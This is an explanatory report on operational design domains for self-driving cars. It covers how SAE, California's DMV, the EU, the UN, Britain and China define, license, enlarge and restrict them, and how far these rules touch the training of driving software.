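# Operational design domains in autonomous driving as a precedent for bounding AI deployment

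## What is an operational design domain?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions a self-driving system is designed to handle: the roads, places, speeds, weather and times of day. Road regulators control self-driving cars mainly by licensing a domain and then checking how the cars behave inside it. They have hardly any rules on how companies train the software, so the domain is a possible precedent for limiting what other AI systems do without regulating how people build them.

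Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has filed its operational design domain with the state of California. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at any speed limit and any hour. It also covers all rain and fog, with the software slowing the car as either gets heavier. It excludes driverless trips when snow or ice has built up widely on the road or when the route leaves a mapped area. In November 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) extended that area to the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). If a car runs into conditions outside its limits, the system is supposed to bring it to a safe stop.

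### Driving, fallback and the levels of automation

The usual definition of an operational design domain comes from J3016, a voluntary vocabulary for driving automation from the engineering association SAE International. The April 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, defines it as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" or one of its features "is specifically designed to function". California's regulations use much the same words.

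SAE's list of conditions includes weather, geography, time of day, traffic and road features, but it is not exhaustive, and a manufacturer can set limits on any of them. All the limits must hold at once, so a system designed for clear days on downtown streets is outside its domain when those streets are foggy. For the same reason, SAE specifies that a feature has a single domain with many variables, rather than separate domains for roads and weather.

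Inside its domain, the system performs the dynamic driving task, SAE's name for the moment-to-moment work of driving. The task covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what turns up, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other people with lights or horn. It excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel, so a robotaxi that performs the whole task still goes where a passenger or dispatcher sends it. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform the whole task on a sustained basis.

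When something breaks or the car reaches the limits of its operational design domain, SAE calls the response the fallback. A human may take over the driving, or either the human or the system may bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the failure and the road, this can mean simply stopping in the lane, or pulling on to the shoulder, switching on the hazard lights and calling for help.

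SAE grades automation from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5. The grade depends on who performs the driving task, who performs the fallback and whether the system is limited to a domain. At level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but a human driver watches the road throughout and steps in when necessary. At level 3 the system performs the whole driving task inside its domain, but a person must be ready to take over after an alert, with at least several seconds to do so. At level 4 the system also performs the fallback, so nobody has to watch the road or be ready to take over. Level 5 systems do the same without being limited to a domain.

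Levels 4 and 5 therefore differ only in the operational design domain. SAE's example is the airport people mover. Driverless shuttles on closed courses have run at level 4 for decades, because a fixed track behind physical barriers is an easy domain. A driverless taxi in San Francisco is also at level 4, so the level does not indicate how much harder its job is.

A level 5 system must be able to drive wherever a typically skilled human driver could. It may pull over and wait in a white-out, on glare ice or at a flooded road, because the human would be stuck there too. Waymo's California domain covers all hours, speed limits and road types, and any amount of rain, so only its exclusion of snow and its limit to a mapped area keep the service at level 4.

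### From "driving mode" to a written specification

The first edition of SAE's J3016, published in January 2014, used the term "driving mode" for kinds of driving such as merging on an expressway or crawling in a jam. The September 2016 edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), added the term "operational design domain". A domain could include driving modes as well as limits on geography, weather, speed and time. By 2021 SAE was advising people not to use "driving mode" to describe a domain, because it was imprecise and left out too many of the relevant conditions.

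American regulators took up the term in the same month, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, published its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016). The policy gave manufacturers guidance that included a 15-point safety assessment. One point was the operational design domain, which the U.S. Department of Transportation explained as how and where the vehicle "is supposed to function and operate". According to the National Law Review's summary, the guidance encouraged manufacturers to document each system's road types, geographic areas, speed range and environmental conditions, and to explain them in plain language in the owner's manual.

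That still left each company to choose its own terms. In April 2020 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group whose members included Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Uber's self-driving unit, offered a shared set in its *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain*. The consortium recommended working from the bottom up. A developer first picks the actual streets and records what is on them, such as curves, signals, school zones, places prone to flooding and gaps in mobile coverage. It then tests the system there to find out what the cars will have to avoid, and writes up the allowed and excluded conditions. The consortium advised against the top-down alternative of naming a class of road, such as "minor arterials", because engineers apply those labels inconsistently and the labels leave out most of what a car has to deal with on a particular road.

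The consortium also borrowed scales, many of them from meteorologists. Light rain is up to 0.10 inch an hour, and heavy rain is above 0.30. Fog severity runs from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning visibility of 200 feet or less.

These numbers are less precise than they look. The consortium cautions that a car whose domain includes "moderate rain" does not necessarily measure rainfall. The phrase is a proxy for how much the rain blocks the sensors, in terms a rider or city official can follow. The consortium also holds that no third party can establish a system's complete domain by testing it, because the domain is part of the design and depends on the maker's technology, business model and handling of risk. If that is right, an outside authority has to start from the domain the manufacturer declares, which it can then test and add limits to.

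Later in 2020, the British Standards Institution published PAS 1883, a taxonomy of domain attributes. ISO (2023), the international standards body, issued ISO 34503, which sets requirements for a hierarchy of static and dynamic operating conditions and for the format developers use to define a domain from them. The standard applies mainly to automation levels 3 and 4.

The consortium wrote an example description for an imaginary service in downtown Detroit, once as a table and once as a paragraph. The version below combines the two. Where the consortium gave only the allowed value, the excluded value listed here is its opposite.

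| Condition | Allowed | Excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geography | City centre bounded by I-75, I-375, M-10 and Atwater Street | Area around the police department and the Department of Public Safety |
| Road type | Streets with lanes at least 12 feet wide | Streets with narrower lanes |
| Speed | Up to 35 mph | Above 35 mph |
| Weather | Light rain or light snow | Standing water or snow cover on the road |
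| Light | Sun at or above the horizon | Twilight and night |
| Traffic | Streets under ordinary signs and signals | Work zones, which the operator takes off the route map as needed |
| Connectivity | Working cellular connection | No cellular connection |

By comparison, Waymo's California domain is very coarse, with one weather exclusion and no figures for rain, wind or lane width. Both descriptions are acceptable, and the maker chooses how much detail to give. SAE notes in a footnote that the maker may also set the limits for business reasons, such as expected revenue or risk management, so the breadth of a domain is only weak evidence of how capable the system is.

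*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, treats a developer's statement of a level and a domain as a promise to the public. Some of these promises are more informative than others. A rider in the imaginary Detroit example would know not to expect a car after sunset, but a rider in San Francisco could not have learned from Waymo's list of accepted weather that the service would stop for a storm.

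### The designed domain, the geofence and the road as found

It did stop, in November 2026, and the episode helps distinguish three things that people tend to confuse when they use "domain" loosely: the conditions the maker built the system for, the area on the app's map, and the conditions the car happens to be driving through.

The designed domain depends on engineering, so it changes when the maker changes the system or gathers enough evidence to vouch for it somewhere new. Waymo describes a validation process that it completes before driverless operation begins in any new area.

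A geofence is a software boundary on a map, and it enforces only the geographical part of a domain. In normal operation, a level 4 car will not cross it. The fence can be much tighter than the design requires, for reasons unrelated to driving. *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* (Curry, 2026) reports that when Waymo won approval for a wider paid territory in August 2026, the company said expansion would take time because it had to set up depots and charging first. Public officials can also move the fence. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced rules that let local emergency officials declare a temporary "do not enter" zone, which any driverless car already inside must leave.

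A regulator can also restrict where a car may drive without changing the conditions it was designed for. On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after cars had driven into construction zones, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo had listed freeways first among its accepted road types in a filing three months earlier, and the DMV's order did not change that list.

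A car also meets conditions, such as weather, that a geographic boundary cannot keep out. Several Waymo taxis stalled on Bay Area streets in heavy rain in mid-November, and on 23 November the company suspended service there again ahead of forecast storms and flooding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The Bay Area was on the approved map, and Waymo's domain includes all rain. Read literally, the domain also includes a flooded junction, because the only weather Waymo excludes is widespread snow or ice.

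Waymo stopped the service under a clause that reserves its right to tighten its operating limits at any time, for some or all of its cars. But the company can't tighten them in response to weather it doesn't yet know about. In Atlanta in May 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped in deep water before the National Weather Service had issued any warning or advisory, the company said in CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*.

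The boundary of an operational design domain is also less clear in practice than in its written definition. SAE gives the example of a level 3 highway system that needs visible lane markings. If the markings disappear for a short stretch, the system may continue by following its map or the car ahead, and SAE does not count that as leaving the domain. If they stay hidden for longer, the system alerts the human to take over. The ADS determines when a temporary change counts as leaving the domain, so the boundary depends partly on how well the car can sense its situation.

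### Limits on use and limits on training

Every entry in the Detroit table and in Waymo's California domain describes the circumstances of use rather than the driving data the software learned from, the size of the model or the training method. Waymo could retrain its software from scratch without changing the description of its domain. The same description already covers two different vehicles, the Jaguar I-PACE and the newer Ojai.

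A limit on a system's operational design domain restricts where and when it may operate, but leaves the developer free to choose how to build it. A government could instead limit training by forbidding certain data, capping computing power or requiring a particular method, and the effects would follow the finished system wherever it ran. A domain limit needs conditions that people can name in advance and check afterwards, and roads, speeds and hours of daylight are unusually well suited to this.

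A general-purpose AI agent is a system built on a general AI model that works on multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, code or accounts. Its developer intends it for open-ended work, so its operating conditions depend largely on what users ask it to do and what they connect it to.

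## How do regulators turn the domain into a legal limit?

In most places with rules for driverless cars, the manufacturer writes down its operational design domain and asks an authority for permission to operate within it. If the authority finds the evidence good enough, it grants permission, and the company must stay within the conditions it declared. US federal regulators don't approve domains, which leaves the job to the states. California's DMV calls the state's rules the most comprehensive in the country.

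### Three permits in California

The DMV rewrote its 2018 rules on 28 April 2026, and a company now works through three permits in order. A drivered testing permit lets its cars drive themselves while a test driver sits at the wheel, ready to take over. A driverless testing permit lets the company leave the driver's seat empty, though it can't charge for rides. A deployment permit lets it sell or lease the cars or run a paid service.

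The 2018 rules did not make companies take these steps in order, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing that June. By then 36 companies held a permit to test with a human driver, six had received a permit to test without one, and three had received a permit to deploy cars without one.

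A company must complete a minimum number of test miles on public roads at each testing stage, and more if it later wants to change its deployment permit. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the mileage requirements for deployment.

| Vehicle | Miles with a test driver | Miles without a driver | Extra miles to change a deployment permit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
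| Light-duty | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Heavy-duty (10,001 pounds or more) | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| Low-speed (up to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The company must drive these miles "throughout the intended operational design domain", so it has to settle on a domain first. Truck makers can drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles at each stage in other states, provided the domain there is the same as the Californian one or comparable to it. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* defines the "same" domain as one with identical road types, lane layouts, speed range, environmental conditions and traffic. A "comparable" domain is one the DMV judges similar enough in the main respects to show that the truck could cope in California.

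In its deployment application, the company identifies the domain and certifies that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. It also lists the common conditions the vehicles can't handle reliably (the DMV's examples include snow, fog, black ice, wet roads and construction zones) and describes what a car does when it meets one. Whoever completes each document signs it under penalty of perjury. If the company plans to sell the cars, each buyer must confirm in an agreement that they understand the system's restrictions before first using it.

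The company must also tell the local authorities its domain, the public roads it will use, and its days and hours of operation. The DMV's rules do not give cities a veto. In January 2023, when San Francisco's transport authority wanted to stop Waymo from offering a commercial service across the whole city, it had to ask another state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, to reject Waymo's request.

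The main evidence in the application is the safety case, a structured argument that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists what the company must cover, including the domain, testing, remote operations and incident response, and has a brief heading for "artificial intelligence safety".

The DMV asks for a comprehensive description of the safety case rather than all the supporting evidence, which it says "may be highly technical and voluminous". It doesn't require a particular standard, on the grounds that no single standard covers automated driving, so each company explains which standards and methods it used. The department can bring in outside experts to review the description. It had proposed that companies submit a revised version within ten business days of any material change, but dropped the idea after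 commenters objected that the meaning of "material" was unclear. The department therefore sees the safety case when a company submits an application or when officials ask for it.

The DMV approves the application if this information satisfies it that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". It bases this judgement on the company's account of its system, which the company supports with its own test miles and crash reports.

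For heavy trucks, the DMV sets part of the domain. Manufacturers must use specified routes that are legal for the truck's size and weight. The trucks must also stay off local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, unless the road is on a direct route between places such as depots, distribution centres and charging stations. The department says it wanted to keep trucks away from complicated surroundings such as residential neighbourhoods and school zones. It originally also asked for a list of every route, but dropped this requirement after commenters said the list would be a burden to maintain as fleets grew.

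### What California can do after approval

Emergency officials can also shrink the declared domain at short notice. Since 1 July 2026, a company with a deployment permit for light vehicles has had to respond to emergency geofencing messages from police, firefighters and dispatchers. The official identifies the area by street address, junction or coordinates, and the company has two minutes to order its fleet to leave or avoid it. The deadline applies only to the order, so a blocked car may take longer to leave. A company that ignores the messages may have its permit restricted or suspended.

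Under the 2018 rules, the DMV's only formal response to a company's failures was to suspend or revoke its permit. Cars run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, froze at junctions, blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire engine. Officials didn't want to shut the whole service down, so in August 2023 they negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in its fleet. The department's new powers closely match that deal, as the California Assembly points out.

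The DMV can now order a company to run fewer cars in a given area, limit the domain by place, road type or weather, shorten its operating hours, or put a test driver back in the car. Its announcement of the rules also lists speed limits. It can impose restrictions immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning that someone is substantially likely to suffer a severe injury before officials can finish investigating. To get a restriction lifted, the company sends data on how it has fixed the problem. The November 2026 ban on Waymo's driverless freeway trips is the kind of order these rules allow, since the DMV removed one road type and let the cars keep driving on other streets.

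The DMV can still suspend or revoke a permit, usually with 30 days' notice. It can act immediately if a company misrepresented safety information, deployed driving functions that it hadn't disclosed, or has cars under an open federal recall of the driving system. The listed grounds don't include driving outside the declared domain, so the DMV would have to treat it as a breach of the rules in general, a misleading statement in the application, or an unreasonable risk.

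By June 2026 the California DMV had taken formal action against only two manufacturers, Cruise and Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Police officers can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the manufacturer has to pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. The Assembly's paper criticises these notices because they carry no specified penalty and it is unclear what the DMV would do with them.

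### No approval at the federal level

Car makers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA doesn't test or approve a model before it goes on sale. By law, these standards must be specific and objective. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, reports that none of them covered automated driving as of March 2026. A company whose robotaxi meets the ordinary standards therefore needs no federal permission for the streets, hours or weather in which it operates.

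A company does need NHTSA's consent if its vehicle lacks equipment that the standards require. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, built a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, so it needs an exemption. Federal law caps such exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. The cap limits how many people the vehicles can affect, but it doesn't restrict where they may drive. NHTSA grants the exemption for the missing equipment and does not approve a domain by doing so.

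Federal action on the driving itself mostly comes after something has gone wrong. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect reports it to NHTSA, and a recall may follow. Under California's rules, the DMV can immediately suspend the recalled cars.

The split between federal and state powers also partly explains why California regulates the domain. The DMV proposed some requirements for equipment inside the vehicle, including controls that would let a firefighter override the system. Companies objected, and the department narrowed the requirements to match state law, noting that "vehicle equipment and design mandates" belong to NHTSA. California can license where, when and how a car operates, but it has little room to dictate how a manufacturer builds it. Its focus on the domain is therefore weaker evidence for domain limits than it would be if the state had been free to regulate either the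 domain or the design.

NHTSA has considered a larger role. It proposed a federal evaluation programme whose application form had sections on a vehicle's operations and location (NHTSA, 2025). In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. In July, NHTSA began asking for comments on an update to its voluntary guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The agency plans to release the drafts topic by topic.

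### The European Union's three permitted uses

In the European Union, a national authority has to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, a process called type approval. Since 2022 these authorities have been able to approve fully automated vehicles, but only for the uses listed in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The vehicle can carry passengers or goods within a predefined area, run "hub to hub" on a predefined route with fixed start and end points, or park itself without a driver, which the regulation calls automated valet parking. The list does not include a private car that drives itself anywhere its owner wants to go.

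Within one of these uses, the manufacturer describes its own domain. The application has entries for "Operational design domain/Boundary conditions", the sensors, the software architecture, the safety concept and the testing. The manufacturer also states that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, then assesses the vehicle against a set of traffic scenarios.

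The Commission considers risk unreasonable if, inside the declared domain, the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle "in comparable transportation services and situations". A manufacturer that declares a narrow domain therefore also narrows the comparison. A shuttle for a business park must be at least as safe as human-driven shuttles in similar places, but its approval is not evidence that it would be as safe as a human-driven taxi in central Paris.

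EU approval also doesn't entitle a vehicle to drive in any particular city. Member states keep the right to regulate the circulation and safe operation of automated vehicles, including in local transport services, and they don't have to set aside areas, routes or car parks for them. A manufacturer could therefore hold an EU-wide approval and still have nowhere to run a service.

The EU also limits the number of vehicles. Driverless vehicles have reached the market through a small-series scheme, which exempts them from certain approval requirements as long as no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type are registered in the EU each year. The European Commission had planned rules for unlimited production by July 2024, but it took the first step only in March 2026. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers only automated valet parking, where the technology was ready for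 large-scale production and the cars move slowly.

In return for lifting the cap on numbers, the Commission set tighter technical requirements for valet parking. The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and the manufacturer has to name a maximum speed that suits the particular car park. The manufacturer picks test scenarios from a list according to the system's domain, while the authority sets the pass marks and can require extra scenarios from within that domain. The amendment also replaced "predefined parking facilities" in the description of valet parking with a reference to an operational design domain, which gave manufacturers more say in describing where the system operates.

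Manufacturers have to report safety data from vehicles in use to the approval authorities. Under the EU's general vehicle-approval law, Regulation 2018/858, the authorities can order a recall or withdraw the approval if a vehicle does not comply. The Commission can also fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. Member states can separately stop a service on their own roads.

### The United Nations rules of June 2026

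On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two sets of rules for automated driving. They have much the same technical content but fall under different treaties because countries approve cars in different ways.

Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries in a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China. Twelve parties voted for it, including the EU, Japan and the UK, and three abstained, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It does not bind manufacturers directly. Each country decides through its own lawmaking process how much of the text to adopt, and it can set stricter rules. Sidley's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

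Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the text on 30 July. The text counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the regulation can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News had expected entry into force to take about a month.

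Under both texts, the manufacturer describes the domain. Sidley's summary of the draft lists geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, and the other road users the system must handle. The manufacturer then builds a safety case for that domain and runs a safety management system, which auditors check periodically. Authorities assess whether the tests and simulations are credible and can ask for demonstrations or more testing. After the vehicles go on sale, the manufacturer monitors them and reports safety problems.

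The draft rules set general requirements and few numerical limits. They say, for example, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and UN News describes the overall standard as driving at least as well as a competent human. The drafters chose to rely more on the safety case, audits and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's representative explained in the reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach lets one text cover both a parking system and a motorway truck, whose domains have almost nothing in common. It also makes the result depend heavily on how well the official reading the safety case understands it.

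Mutual recognition makes that official's competence more important. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities would also apply to countries that only accept approvals granted elsewhere, and the UK's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A country that accepts an approval therefore relies on the granting authority's reading of the domain and the safety case.

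The UN has no inspectors, and national authorities handle enforcement. A company that operates outside its domain would face whatever penalties the host country's law sets.

### Britain and China

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The authorisation specifies the locations and circumstances in which each self-driving feature is meant to work, and the transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw it. The act also makes a named company answerable for how the vehicle drives. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole act in operation in the second half of 2027.

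China has gone further by publishing a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, for level 3 and level 4 systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published it on 30 July 2026, and it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. China's representative told the UN working group that the national rules build on the draft global regulation with "additional and more detailed provisions".

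### How a domain grows

California has the clearest procedure for enlarging a domain. A company with a deployment permit must submit an amended application before it makes any of seven changes:

- moving to a different SAE level, or adding one
- adding a new type of road
- raising the maximum speed by more than 15 mph
- adding a new geographic area
- removing a restricted condition, such as fog, from its list
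- adding a new make or model of vehicle
- changing the days or hours of operation

The list mostly covers expansions. A company can stop driving in heavy rain without approval, as Waymo did in November 2026, but a company that had excluded heavy rain would need approval to start. Hours are an odd exception. The rule covers any change to them, so a company would apparently need approval even to close earlier. A company with a permit for 35 mph could raise its top speed to 50 mph without an amended application, as long as it didn't move on to a new type of road. New driving software, on its own, is not on the list.

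Suppose a robotaxi company has a permit for city streets at up to 45 mph and wants to add freeways at 65 mph. It has to apply because this changes the road type and the speed. It updates its safety case, drives at least 25,000 test miles, notifies the local authorities and pays a $3,275 fee. If it wants to test on the freeways without a driver, it first has to test there with one and get its driverless testing permit modified. The DMV has 30 business days to say whether the application is complete, and for cars without a driver it can't approve the change until 30 days after a public notice. The company can't offer freeway rides until the DMV approves the change.

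This is much less than the total for a new light-vehicle company, which must test for at least 100,000 miles over two stages before it can deploy driverless cars, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. A large operator can also cover 25,000 miles quickly. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, or around 60,000 a day. The rule requires the miles to come from throughout the intended domain, but it doesn't set a minimum share for the new part. Officials would have to judge from the safety case whether a company had done enough of its testing on freeways.

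A California robotaxi company needs approval from the Public Utilities Commission as well as the DMV before it can charge for rides in a larger domain. For Waymo's latest expansion, which began before the new mileage rules, the DMV gave its approval in November 2025 and the commission approved paid rides in August 2026.

In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise to run a paid service around the clock, and the incidents that led to the voluntary fleet cut began within days. Cruise lost its driverless permits after a serious crash that October and never got them back. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV could reverse an expansion like the one in August and leave the rest of the permit in place.

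Other regimes handle growth in different ways:

| Regime | What a company needs for a larger domain |
| --- | --- |
| US federal law | No federal approval, provided the vehicle itself meets the standards or has an exemption |
| EU | The member state's agreement for a new local area, and a change in the Commission's regulation for a use outside the three it lists |
| UN rules | A safety case that covers the wider domain, assessed under national procedures |
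| UK | A variation of the authorisation by the transport secretary |

Under the EU's valet-parking rules, manufacturers must also include in the operating manual a process for assessing planned changes to the domain. The domain can change without any change to the car, for example when a car park adds a floor or moves its entrance.

### The manufacturer proposes and the authority accepts

Each of these regulators has the manufacturer state where its system works, then accepts the claim, asks for more evidence or refuses. This fits the industry consortium's view that outsiders can't discover a system's full domain by testing it. Officials also set some limits themselves, such as California's ban on trucks in residential streets, the EU's 30 km/h limit for parking or a fire chief's emergency zone. These limits narrow the domain a manufacturer could otherwise propose.

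Letting the manufacturer define the domain is practical, because it knows the system best and pays for the testing. But this also lets the manufacturer decide how precise the limit is, and it has an incentive to be vague. In California, a company that lists fog as a restricted condition must apply, and drive another 25,000 test miles, before it can remove the restriction. It avoids this requirement if it never lists fog, although it must then convince the DMV at the start that its cars can handle fog.

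The DMV can return an application for corrections if the details are deficient, and it can refuse a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk. But because Waymo's filing includes all rain, the DMV would have struggled to argue that the cars that stalled in the November storms had left their domain, and would instead have had to show that they were dangerous within it.

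## Do the rules say anything about how the system was trained?

The rules say very little about training. A learned driving system gets much of its behaviour from data. Engineers feed it recordings or simulations of driving, and an algorithm adjusts the software's internal numbers until the output is good enough. No US, EU or UN rule for driverless cars specifies which recordings a company must use, how large its model can be or which algorithm it must run.

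The EU and UN rules for self-driving cars cover parts of a manufacturer's development process as well as how the car drives. In countries with type approval, a retrained system can need a new approval before it goes on the road.

### What the rules require instead

The European Commission requires a car to cope with the same kinds of traffic scenarios whether engineers wrote its driving rules by hand or trained a neural network. It sorts these scenarios by difficulty in its approval process. Nominal scenarios are the ordinary situations a car can expect inside its domain. Critical scenarios are rare or strain the system, such as heavy rain or low sun shining into the cameras. Failure scenarios involve a component breaking down.

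The Commission thought these systems were too complex for tests alone to be enough. It also requires documents from the manufacturer, data from vehicles in use and a safety management system, which is the set of procedures a company follows to find and control risks.

NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes the safety management system in the UN rules as the system "under which the ADS was developed", so an audit of that system covers development as well as driving. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which lobbies for the US car industry, complained to NHTSA that the draft regulated manufacturers' internal processes. Its examples included the section on simulation, which in places covers the qualifications of individual staff.

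None of the six parts of NHTSA's summary of the draft is about training, though a regulator that checks who runs the simulator could also check who picks the training data. The draft did include a statement on the use of artificial intelligence. In December 2025 two industry bodies, OICA for car makers and CLEPA for parts suppliers, proposed clarifying that statement, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

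Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer group, describes three tiers of reporting in the draft for vehicles already on sale: prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on significant ones, and periodic reports on trends. The group also wants companies to report the miles their vehicles drive, since a crash count means little without them.

Regulators are also looking for warning signs that appear before a crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented research to the UN working group in October 2026 on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. An authority can use measures like these without knowing anything about the software.

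### Why regulators prefer to judge the driving

The UN global regulation was intended to be "performance based and technology neutral", a phrase the Alliance quotes from the text. Technology neutrality means that a requirement applies in the same way however a company builds its system. AAMVA (2026), the association of American officials who run driver licensing and vehicle registration, also supported performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. Neutral rules also stay useful for longer as technology changes. If regulators had written detailed rules for training software to recognise pedestrians in labelled photographs, for example, those rules would fit poorly with newer systems that learn the whole driving task at once.

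The driving test is a familiar model for this approach. Consumer Reports argues that the system takes over as driver, so regulators should evaluate it as one. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), by the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental think tank with 69 member countries, describes how this works for people. A person shows physical fitness, knowledge of the rules and practical skill, and the authority then trusts them to drive safely enough.

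The comparison has limits. An examiner can learn a lot from a short test because people who can merge and park usually also recognise a child chasing a ball. Software may not generalise this way. ITF concludes that neither driver licensing nor ordinary vehicle certification suits automated vehicles. A pass is also hard to define. The UN standard is a "competent and careful human driver", and both Consumer Reports and the Alliance told NHTSA that it lacked objective criteria for measuring this.

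Another reason is that learned software is hard to inspect. An official can read a hand-written rule about stopping at red lights, but in a neural network the same behaviour may be spread across millions of numbers. The ITF adds that machine-learning systems can behave differently even when they receive the same sensor inputs, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

Officials don't yet have a method for auditing the training either. The UN vehicle forum's group on artificial intelligence grew out of *AI*, a proposal from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. *AI* noted that manufacturers were presenting vehicles with AI in safety-critical functions while approval authorities lacked "a frame of reference for auditing such development processes". ITF thinks authorities will struggle to acquire the auditing skills because those skills are concentrated in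 private companies.

But judging safety cases also takes expertise. The Alliance claims that no jurisdiction can currently assess them in the depth the UN text expects. The Alliance would benefit from lighter review, but the UN proposal concedes much the same about AI. Consumer Reports worries that without independent checks, a safety case would become a "documentation exercise".

American federal safety standards must be objective, which is a further obstacle to rules about training. A standard can require a car to stop within a certain distance, but it would be difficult to write one requiring the company to train the car on representative data, because no test of the finished car would show whether the company had done so. According to the Alliance, NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) called safety assurance "typically a process controlled and conducted by the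 manufacturer". NHTSA was already considering how to reform its drafting of standards to keep up with the technology.

NHTSA can also issue ordinary regulations on paperwork and reporting, which don't have to take the form of a vehicle test. The Alliance suggests using such regulations for safety cases, and they could presumably work for records of training data too. Companies would probably resist, since the Alliance already fears that safety documents will expose trade secrets and be used as evidence in American lawsuits.

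### Retrained software counts as new software

Regulators pay more attention to training when it changes a system they have already approved. A company can freeze a trained model and install the same version in every car. If it instead let the cars keep learning as they drove, their software would gradually diverge from the version the authority had assessed.

Safety systems that need approval don't currently learn incrementally in the field, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a description by the UN vehicle forum's AI group. When a company retrains one, it has to treat the result as a new version, verify and validate it again, and get it reassessed before releasing it as a controlled update under UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates.

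In September 2022, the UN working party on automated vehicles discussed *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper from the FIA, the international motoring federation. The car makers' delegate agreed that new AI-based versions of software relevant to a vehicle's approval needed approval before deployment. The delegate from the International Telecommunication Union wanted the software frozen and tested first.

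The FIA went further and preferred narrow AI and supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. It called this position on the training method conservative. The US delegate questioned the need to regulate AI at all. The AI group's later summary lists reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, and generative AI among other methods, without restricting companies to any of them.

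To track versions in the EU, a manufacturer gives an identification number to the part of its driving software that is relevant to approval. The Commission's definition of a vehicle type also includes the "system characteristics and design" of the driving system, so a big enough redesign can produce a new type, which needs its own approval.

Under these rules, retraining triggers a review, mainly of the new system's safety, so an authority could approve the new version without learning which data had changed. Reviewing each version is still useful because every car in a fleet runs the same software. ITF points out that an update can lead to a cluster of crashes with a common cause, which a forecast based on random, independent failures would be unlikely to predict.

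The United States has no equivalent, either federally or in California. The closest California's rules come to training is the "artificial intelligence safety" heading for safety cases.

### The AI Act leaves cars to car law

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act regulates training by requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to manage their training data properly. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. However, almost none of the Act applies directly to automated driving systems.

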